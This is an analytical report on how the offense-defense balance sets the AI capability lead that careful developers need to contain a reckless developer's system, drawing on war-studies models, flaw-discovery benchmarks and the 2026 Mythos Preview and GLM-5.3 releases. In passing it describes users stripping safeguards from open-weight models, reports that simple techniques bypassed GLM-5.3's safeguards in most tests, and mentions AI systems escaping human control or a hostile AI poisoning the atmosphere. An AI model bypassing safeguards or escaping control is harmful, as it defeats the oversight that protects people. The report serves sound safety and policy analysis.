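# How the offense-defense balance sets the AI lead needed to contain a reckless developer's system

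## The question and its terms

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, describes how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with stopping it. People who work on AI safety have applied it to the problem of reckless developers, meaning AI developers that do not take adequate precautions. A reckless developer may release a system that does great harm, and careful developers, who do take adequate precautions, cannot prevent this just by making their own systems safe. If the careful developers have stronger AI, they can use it for defense. How much stronger it must be depends on how hard it is to defend.

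Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from such a model. Within a week, some users have done so. Copies now run on thousands of machines that nobody has a list of, and a few of the people running them want to bring down a power grid. Three other developers have models about seven months ahead. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found roughly that gap in cyber capabilities between the best closed models and the best public one. Can those better models, working for software makers and grid operators, contain the published one?

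Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, thought that in many scenarios good AGIs could not defend the world against out-of-control ones. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) One reason was that attack may be easier than defense. Byrnes also expected that people would not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and that resources would run short. Byrnes suggested that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* leaves the question more open and considers each threat separately. If defensive AI could decisively shift the balance toward defense in the domains that matter most, the world would depend less on hard-to-reach global agreements, such as a pause in AI development.

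### What counts as containment

"Holding the system in check" could mean that no attack ever causes a catastrophe, that the total damage stays within some bound, or that the careful side finds every copy and shuts it down. A lead that is ample for one of these can be far too small for another.

Limiting damage is an easier goal than preventing every catastrophe. Banks, for example, accept some card fraud as long as the losses stay limited. A defense that stops 99 attacks in 100 does well if each successful attack costs a million dollars, but badly if a single one would be a catastrophe. If a hundred groups each attack once, with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, the defense would have to stop all but about one attack in 10,000. Against the same attackers with the same tools,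 the careful side needs a much larger lead to prevent every catastrophe than to limit damage.

To shut the system down, the careful side becomes the attacker, because it has to search other people's machines, break into them and destroy something the owners are hiding. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay on AI and biotechnology, uses invented countries to make the general point that strong defenses at home do not enable a country to neutralize an adversary whose own defenses are even stronger. Models that could protect every power grid in the world might still fail to find the last copy of the system on somebody's laptop. But if a dangerous system runs only in a large data center, switching it off may be easier than guarding everything it could attack.

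From here on, containment means keeping a dangerous AI system, or the people using it, from causing a catastrophe, whether by shutting the system down or by other means. The required lead is the smallest lead that keeps the chance of a successful attack (or the number of successful attacks, where attacks are many and small) below a chosen limit. That limit could be one catastrophe in a hundred years or one in a million years, which are very different targets.

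### The offense-defense balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the concept the form still used today in a 1978 article about why states that only want to be safe still arm against each other. When one state makes itself more secure, it tends to make its neighbors less secure, and they respond in kind. Jervis argued that how bad this problem gets depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. A state can become much safer while its neighbors lose only a little security if defense has the advantage, but they have good reason for alarm if offense does.

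Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that Jervis meant two things by the balance. One is how much a side must spend on defense to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack. The other is whether striking first is an advantage, given the forces both sides already have. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued that first-strike advantage should be a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Striking first can be an advantage even when defense is less expensive than attack. A cheap lock may defeat expensive burglar's tools, for example, but the burglar can still gain by breaking in before the owner installs it. Here, the balance refers only to how much effort on one side offsets how much on the other.

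Sean Lynn-Jones, then a scholar of international security at Harvard, defined the offense-defense balance in 1995 as a ratio of costs. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a defending state that has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that Lynn-Jones's definition requires the same ratio at every level of investment, so if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million must just offset $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on what the defender has actually deployed, so it may differ between a small defense and a large one. This difference matters for AI, which can raise the effort of both sides at once. Both definitions also treat success as all or nothing, which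 suits a conquest better than a campaign of cyberattacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected success of an attack from the efforts of the two sides.

Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagined measuring this ratio at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on troops and any conventional weapons on the market. The attacking commander gets more money for each successive exercise, until the attackers win every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time. The balance is the attacker's budget at that point divided by the defender's. A high number means a strong defense, which is why Lynn-Jones remarked that "defense-offense balance" would be the more exact name.

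To find the required lead, we hold the attacker's effort fixed and raise the defender's until attacks fail as often as the chosen limit requires. The lead is the ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) proposed a similar measure from the attacker's side, the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. It also offered an alternative, the chance that a determined aggressor succeeds against a target with comparable resources.

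Van Evera also explained why a change in who is ahead, and by how much, matters more when attack is easier. Suppose one state has twice the forces of another, and then the positions reverse. If attackers need a 3 to 1 advantage to conquer, the reversal means little, since neither state could have conquered the other before or after. If they need only 1.5 to 1, the state that could have conquered the other can now be conquered by it.

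None of this gives a single number for a whole technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives an example in which the balance changes with the goal and the target, even though the attacker stays the same. A country that wants half of a mountainous neighbor's territory must spend three times what the neighbor spends on defense, a balance of 3:1. If it wants all of the territory, the neighbor's small population has to spread out to defend it, and the balance falls to 1:1. Against another neighbor with an exposed coast, the balance is 1:2.

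Whether offense or defense has the advantage depends on the kind of attack, which is why the literature seems to contradict itself. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that offense has often won out historically because the defender must secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one. Van Evera wrote that conquest is almost never easier than defense, but he meant taking and holding territory, and an attacker who only wants to do damage doesn't have to hold anything. Attacks using AI vary at least as much. The same model might help one person break into a hospital's network and another design a pathogen. The hospital can download a fix in minutes, while a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and administered.

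Scholars have used "dominance" for advantages of different sizes. Lynn-Jones would keep the word for very large ones, while Van Evera called periods "offense dominant" when conquest was merely easier than usual. In this report, offense dominates a domain when stopping an attack takes more effort than mounting it, and defense dominates when stopping it takes less.

### Two units for a lead

The models of conflict above take effort as their input, so the natural measure of a lead is the ratio of the two sides' effective effort. Effective effort is how much useful attacking or defending work a side's AI does in a given time. It depends on how capable the AI is and how many copies the side can run. If the careful side's AI does eight times as much of this work as the reckless side's, the lead is eightfold.

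People who follow AI more often measure a lead in months, as the time the other side needs to reach the careful side's current level. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* plots the best scores of open and closed models over time as two rising curves. The horizontal gap between the curves is the lag, and the vertical gap is the difference in capability. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models were behind by four months on average and by 8 points on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but the company released them more than eight months apart, so a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed number of days.

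If effort doubles at a regular interval, one formula links the two units:

months of lead = doubling time × log2(effort ratio)

The logarithm is the number of times the trailing side must double its effort to reach the careful side's present level. If the careful side has an eightfold lead and the doubling time is four months, the trailing side will have twice its present effort after four months, four times after eight months, and eight times after twelve months. An eightfold ratio is therefore a twelve-month lead (4 × log2(8) = 4 × 3). Conversely, the ratio is 2^(lead in months / doubling time in months), so the seven-month lead in the opening example is a ratio of about 3.4.

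| Effort ratio | Lead at a four-month doubling time | Lead at a seven-month doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 100 | about 27 months | about 47 months |

By the end of those twelve months, the trailing side has reached the careful side's old position, but if both keep doubling every four months, the careful side is still eight times ahead. A model whose weights have been published, however, does not improve by itself. If the model's users have the same resources four months later, the careful side's lead over it will have grown from eightfold to sixteenfold, and the lead keeps growing until somebody publishes a better model.

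The two doubling times in the table come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. Growth since 2023 has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's current fit as about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. The uncertainty in that fit alone means an eightfold lead in time horizon could be between ten and sixteen months.

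All of this assumes that both sides grow steadily at the same pace. The record partly supports this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. But the pace changed within that period, and it may change again. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the reckless side would need 21 months to make up an eightfold gap. When growth is unsteady, the lag shown on a chart can also differ from the lead that matters for containment. The lag is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, while the lead is the time the follower will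 take to reach the leader's present level.

Time horizons also differ from effort, because an agent that can handle tasks twice as long does not necessarily get twice as much attacking or defending done. Time horizons are getting harder to measure, too. METR calls its figures above 16 hours unreliable, and in the updated task set it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Four months is a convenient round number for examples, not an estimate of how fast either side's effort grows in any particular domain.

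### Two claims to test

With the balance and the lead in the same unit, Lynn-Jones's ratio gives a first estimate of the required lead. If the balance is 3:1, attackers need three times the defender's effort, so the careful side needs no lead and, at a four-month doubling time, could be about six months behind. If the balance is 1:6, the careful side needs six times the attacker's effort, or a lead of a little over ten months. Each further halving of the effort needed to attack doubles the required ratio and adds four months to the lead, with no upper limit.

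The required lead shrinks where defense dominates and grows without bound as offense becomes more dominant. In this simple form, both claims assume a ratio that stays the same however much effort the two sides put in. Garfinkel and Dafoe had good reasons to doubt that it does.

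## How the offense-defense balance sets the lead a defender needs

Defenses have gaps, so Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that the ratio stays fixed. If an attacker can march to any gap in a border wall, a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications on its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited that gap in its Second World War invasion plan. Cost seems to have been a significant reason the line stopped there. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much, even though the ratio of their spending would have been the same.

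### What happens when both sides try harder

Their contest success function gives the attacker's expected success S from the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D:

E[S] = F(A, D)

S can be anything that measures how well an attack went, such as the area captured or the number of systems broken into. From this function they define the ratio-for-success:

ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) reaches a chosen level of success)

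The ratio-for-success divides the defender's effort, D, by the attacker's, the reverse of Lynn-Jones's ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack. It can also change as D grows, while Lynn-Jones's ratio can't. A companion measure, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the ratio between the two sides' efforts and gives the success the attacker can expect.

Their model of cyberattacks is about zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows and the defender does not. A system has N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one per unit of effort, until there are none left to find. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

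E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect to have is the number of flaws it has found times the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 each it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

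They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. Their example has ten points along a front. The attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, but with four each the number falls back to 0.8, and with five each nothing gets through. At that level a bigger attack would not help either, because of saturation: every point holds half a unit, and the attacker cannot usefully bring more than one unit to any of them.

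Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also occur without them:

- Local defense superiority: if the defender covers a way in as fully as possible, the attacker gets almost nothing from it. A flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero-day.
- Defensive saturation: with enough effort, the defender covers every way in that fully.
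- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of effort, the attacker is likely to cover at least one way in much better than the defender does, and to gain something that matters there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something that matters if it succeeds anywhere.

Saturation is the condition most likely to fail. To saturate the air around a warship, the defender would need so many interceptor missiles that they would get in each other's way or destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect that more missiles on both sides would favor the attacker at every scale. They find saturation more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover in place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another. They leave pathogens and phishing to future work.

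### From the balance to the lead

The ratio-for-success holds the defender's effort fixed and looks for the smallest attack that works. The required lead turns this around:

required lead = (smallest D for which F(A, D) is at or below the limit) / A

The three cases below use two of Garfinkel and Dafoe's formulas with illustrative numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The figures in months are again based on effort doubling every four months.

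In the zero-day formula, with 100 flaws and a limit of 0.1 expected zero-days, the defender needs a smaller lead against a stronger attacker. If the attacker finds one flaw, the defender must find 90, which takes 90 times the attacker's effort. If the attacker finds 10, the defender must find 99, a lead of 9.9. The defender must find 99.8 against an attacker who finds 50, a lead of 2.0, and 99.9 against one who finds all 100, a lead of 1.0, which means equal effort. The required lead shrinks because the defender has to find nearly every flaw whoever the attacker is, while a stronger attacker puts in more effort. Once the attacker has found every flaw, further effort gains it nothing, so a defender could hold off an attacker that puts in ten times the defender's effort.

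Tightening the limit from 0.1 zero-days to 0.01 only slightly raises the required lead against the attacker who finds 10 flaws, from 9.9 to 9.99.

Missile interception works differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a standard model in which the defender assigns the same number of interceptors to each incoming missile. Each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets through hits the target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

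E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.5, Q is 1, and the limit is 0.1 hits. Each interceptor halves a missile's chance of getting through, so against an attack of A missiles the defender needs log2(A/0.1) interceptors per missile. That is 6.6 for 10 missiles and 13.3 for 1,000, or 7 and 14 when rounded up to whole interceptors. The required lead grows without bound as the attack grows, but very slowly, because each doubling of the attack adds only one interceptor per missile. An attack a hundred times as large requires a lead of 15 months instead of 11. A limit ten times as strict adds 3.3 interceptors per missile, so in this case a stricter limit raises the requirement modestly.

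These results assume that every missile can be stopped. Suppose instead that one missile in 200 flies a path that no interceptor can reach. The expected number of hits then cannot fall below 0.005 × A, however many interceptors the defender buys. This minimum is a risk floor, the risk that remains however much the defender's AI improves. With 10 missiles, the floor is 0.05 hits, below the limit, and a lead of 7.6 is enough. With 19 missiles, the required lead is 11.9. With 20, the floor reaches the limit, and no finite lead is enough.

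| Attacker's effort (flaws found, or missiles) | Required lead, 100 flaws | Required lead, interception | Required lead, interception with 1 missile in 200 unstoppable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.9 (13 months) | 6.6 (11 months) | 7.6 (12 months) |
| 50 | 2.0 (4 months) | 9.0 (13 months) | none is enough |
| 100 | 1.0 (0 months) | 10.0 (13 months) | none is enough |
| 1,000 | 0.1 (can be 13 months behind) | 13.3 (15 months) | none is enough |

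Both kinds of missile defense count as "offense-dominant", but they call for different policies. If every missile is stoppable, a careful side worried about a larger attack should try to extend its lead by a few months. If the floor is above the limit, a longer lead doesn't help, and the careful side has to close off the unreachable path, reduce the number of attackers, or accept more risk. The label can also mislead about which domain is harder. At an effort of 10, the zero-day case requires a larger lead than interception does, although only the zero-day case ever becomes easy for the defender.

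A floor can come from slow adoption of defenses as well as from physics. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that companies will invest in defense. If a hospital never installs updates, an attacker who makes some effort will beat it, and a careful AI company's better model won't help until somebody uses it at the hospital.

### New flaws keep arriving

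The zero-day model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest and both sides apply all their effort in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe guessed that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but said they had not explored this in depth.

Some defenders do think the stock of flaws can run out. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all". Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders, as long as they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

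Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this optimism is justified. They studied attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards, but the mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. Suppose the list is finite, every open weakness has at least some fixed chance of discovery in each round of testing, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. Then, with probability 1, the defender eventually fixes every weakness. If there are 100 weaknesses and each has a 10 percent chance of being found per round, 93 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure of fixing them all. If the list keeps growing, the defender still gets to each weakness eventually, but some other weakness may be open at every moment, so an attacker may always have one to use.

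Defenders can fix all of a system's weaknesses much faster if each repair covers a whole family of them. Majumdar and Chavan consider testing that hits one weakness at random each round. With 100 weaknesses and a separate repair for each, covering them all takes about 519 rounds on average. If the weaknesses fall into ten families of ten, and one repair fixes a family, it takes about 29 rounds.

When new flaws keep arriving, the attacker and defender race to find each one first. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this with a discovery rate for each side. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw first is the attacker's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If 100 new flaws arrive each year and the limit on flaws the attacker finds first is 0.1 per year, the defender must win 999 races in 1,000, so it has to search 999 times as fast. At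 a four-month doubling time, that requires a lead of about 40 months. The required lead stays the same if both sides increase their effort by the same factor, because only the ratio of the rates matters. In the single-round model with 100 flaws, by contrast, matching the attacker's effort was enough once the attacker could find every flaw.

That figure counts every time the attacker finds a flaw first, even if the defender finds and fixes it a minute later. Majumdar and Chavan separate the chance that the attacker finds a flaw first from how long the attacker can then use it. If both sides discover flaws twice as fast and the defender also repairs them twice as fast, the chance stays the same, but the expected time halves. How much this helps depends on the attack. Cutting the time from weeks to hours hurts a spy who needs weeks inside a network, but not an attacker who needs five minutes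 to trip a power station.

Speeding up both sides can even leave the defender worse off. In Cosandal and colleagues' main model, an open flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers. At baseline, the number of attackers on an open flaw grows at a net rate of 0.15, while the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.25 and has an effective patching rate of 0.20. The average flaw is exploited 34 times before it is patched. If AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, patching speeds up to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate jumps to 0.55, because they arrive twice as fast and leave no faster than before. Attackers now multiply faster than the defender discovers flaws, so the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Most flaws would still see a limited number, but a few stay undiscovered for so long that they pull the average up without bound. This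 result assumes that attackers never lose interest in a flaw. If their interest fades with time, as it does in the paper's second model, the average stays finite, so the infinity shouldn't be taken literally. The robust finding seems to be that a defense is only as fast as its slowest step, and that equal improvement on both sides can change which step that is.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

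Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and noted that any tendency to find the same flaws would favor the defender. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, starting with the easiest, an attacker would get a zero-day only by getting further down the list than the defender. A lead of about 1 would then be enough at every level of effort. Against the attacker who finds 10 flaws out of 100, the required lead would fall from 9.9 to about 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, which would help the defender.

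So far, the overlap between the flaws that different models find looks small. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models twelve components from the core of Windows, with no source code and no hint about where any flaws were. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Counting a flaw once for each model that found it gives 110 findings, and for 77 of them, some other model had read the same function but never reported a flaw there. GLM 5.3, one of the weaker models, reported a flaw in a function that all six others had read early in their searches. Having the stronger AI evidently doesn't guarantee that the careful side will find every flaw the weaker AI finds.

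Saturation looks a long way off too, at least for Windows. Microsoft's updates over those nine months fixed 228 flaws that Kim and colleagues could identify in the tested components, and the seven models together had found only 58 of them. In the zero-day model, that puts both sides well within the range where more effort helps the attacker. But the test gave each model only about a day of work per component, and a large software company could devote far more.

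Other tests show more overlap, but they give the models more help. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 known flaws and told them which files to look at. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that pointing a model at the right part of the code already simplifies the search, so results like these are weaker evidence about unguided searches. Each model in HoF-Bench made four identical passes, and 62 percent of the successes appeared in some passes but not all. An attacker running the same model as the defender could therefore find flaws that the defender's run had missed. An obvious remedy is to run the model many times, but spreading the passes over different models worked better in this benchmark.

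### More effort cannot always replace a better model

Writing each side's effort as a single number, A or D, assumes that enough copies of a weak model can match a strong one, which is sometimes false. In the Windows test, Kim and colleagues counted the new flaws each model found in the last third of its budget. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 43, while Grok 4.7 found one and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two. The two weaker models kept submitting reports, but almost none described a new flaw.

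*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three other models three attempts to find each of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Three attempts are too few to show that a model can never find a flaw. But if the reckless side's model can never find some flaws, the careful side is better off than the formulas suggest. The reckless side's users could find only the others, however many copies they ran. If the defender's stronger model found those early, the defender could be safe from these users long before it had found every flaw.

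Missile interception shows the difference between quality and quantity more clearly. Against 1,000 missiles, interceptors that work half the time must outnumber the missiles 13.3 to 1. If better guidance raises the success rate to 90 percent, a ratio of 4 to 1 is enough.

Quality can help the attacker in the same way. In the contest model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI makes a breach more likely whatever the defender does, and also makes the defender's existing protections less effective. The second effect gives the attacker more reason to invest in AI when the defender has invested more, because there is more protection to weaken. The required lead is therefore a somewhat artificial measure, because it holds the attacker's effort fixed while raising the defender's.

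The response can also go the other way, because an attacker may give up. In the game that Majumdar and Chavan analyze, the defender commits to a discovery rate and a repair rate, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker does not search at all if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × search productivity / cost of searching

Doubling both of the defender's rates quadruples the left side. If AI makes the attacker's search ten times cheaper, the right side grows tenfold. Against a criminal gang, this threshold may matter more than the chance of blocking any particular attack, and a careful side that passes it needs no further lead. The threshold gives little reassurance about someone who wants to cause a catastrophe regardless of cost.

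### Has the balance ever shifted much?

Everything so far assumes that new technology can shift the balance a lot. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that there is little historical evidence for this. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen a million-fold, with no noticeable change in the frequency of biological attacks or the damage they do. The share of people who die in war each year varies a lot but shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

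O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replied that deaths in war do not measure the balance, which is a property of a pair of opponents, not of the whole world. The theory predicts more wars when offense has the advantage, but it also predicts longer wars when defense does, and those can kill more people. O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, which no four groups could have done 100,000 years ago. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, cited standard examples of technologies that changed war, such as castles, the cannons that defeated them, and the machine gun. Stewart thought Tabarrok's figures might show that the balance has little effect on how often people fight, but could not show that the balance does not change.

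If attackers and defenders both search for flaws ten million times faster, attackers still find the same share of flaws first. The stability Tabarrok describes in cybersecurity is therefore roughly what one would expect if computing had helped both sides about equally for fifty years. That record is some reason to think they will keep pace with each other in the future. It is much weaker evidence about what happens if a reckless developer suddenly gives attackers a capability that most defenders don't have yet, because that would change the ratio of attackers' speed to defenders' speed.

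O'Keefe's second objection is that an attacker needs an advantage only once, for long enough to win. The people of a conquered country get no benefit if the balance returns to normal a generation later. O'Keefe also pointed out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, even without a trend in the average, which matters most to anyone worried about the worst case. A reader answered that a war in the 1600s could be just as deadly for the countries in it (the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population), and that the world wars stand out because they involved so much of the planet at once. O'Keefe called that a good point.

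There is less disagreement about measurement, which nearly everyone in the exchange found unsatisfactory. One of Tabarrok's readers admitted to lacking a good sense of what people mean by the balance in numbers. Another felt unable to assess it for cyberattacks because so little is public about offensive operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that defensive AI may shift the balance in "sometimes unpredictable ways" and lists how to steer it toward safety as an open question. The required lead has the same weakness. It is well defined once someone has written down F(A, D), but nobody has measured that function for most kinds of attack.

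Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that makes attacking easier also exposes its users to attack. This fits states and criminal gangs fairly well. But Wei Dai noted in the comments that it doesn't fit the case that opens Tabarrok's essay, because someone who wants to destroy the world with an AI-designed pathogen has nothing to defend. O'Keefe added that a hostile AI might have nothing to defend either. If it poisoned the atmosphere, people would have to spend enormous sums to keep breathing, while the AI would hardly be at risk.

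Another commenter, gwern, thought we could learn little from the historical record about weapons that only such an attacker would want. Nuclear bombs far larger than any that exist, or bombs built to spread lasting radioactivity, are technically feasible. No ordinary government has a use for them, so they haven't affected the statistics on war deaths, and fewer than ten countries have ever been able to build them.

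## Zero-day exploitation and the defenders' head start of 2026

Software has provided the closest thing yet to a real test of an AI lead. In April 2026, one developer had a model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to defenders. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at some of the same work. Defenders therefore had a head start of a little under five months, and public records show roughly how they used it and what attackers did next.

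### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Toner had already called such a period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited time between learning what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks such a policy would become more and more invasive and still fail. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A model that can help a novice attack a power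 grid can still do so after better models exist, so a ban would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. On this view, delay is still worthwhile because defenders can use the time.

The buffer can be longer than the head start because it begins with a clear forecast, whereas the head start begins only when defenders have the model. Toner therefore suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a dangerous capability a little and by forecasting such capabilities earlier. Much of the preparation Toner proposes, such as teaching infrastructure operators what to expect and planning how to recover from a large attack, needs no AI. Toner expects that using stronger models to defend against weaker ones will work to some extent in some cases, as one part of a larger effort.

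Toner also lists ways this could fail. The buffer might be too short, or infrastructure operators might find it too hard to change their practices. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also covers only people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

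### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to partners so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of partners at about 50.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is a working attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws. So the defenders' head start was clearest in exploit building, which attackers need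 more than defenders do, though defenders can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then published them under an MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify the model. ExploitBench tests whether models can build exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

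Whether Z.ai was reckless is debatable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Z.ai did delay the release. For measuring what a lead achieves, it matters only that attackers could now run such a model on their own machines, where no company could monitor them.

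### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI estimates the gap at six to seven months, based on an index that combines many cybersecurity benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 has 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview has 165, and the best closed models in October had 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

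The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar ability. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which came out in June, before GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation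 (CAISI), also found that Opus 4.6 was the closest equivalent on cyber skills.

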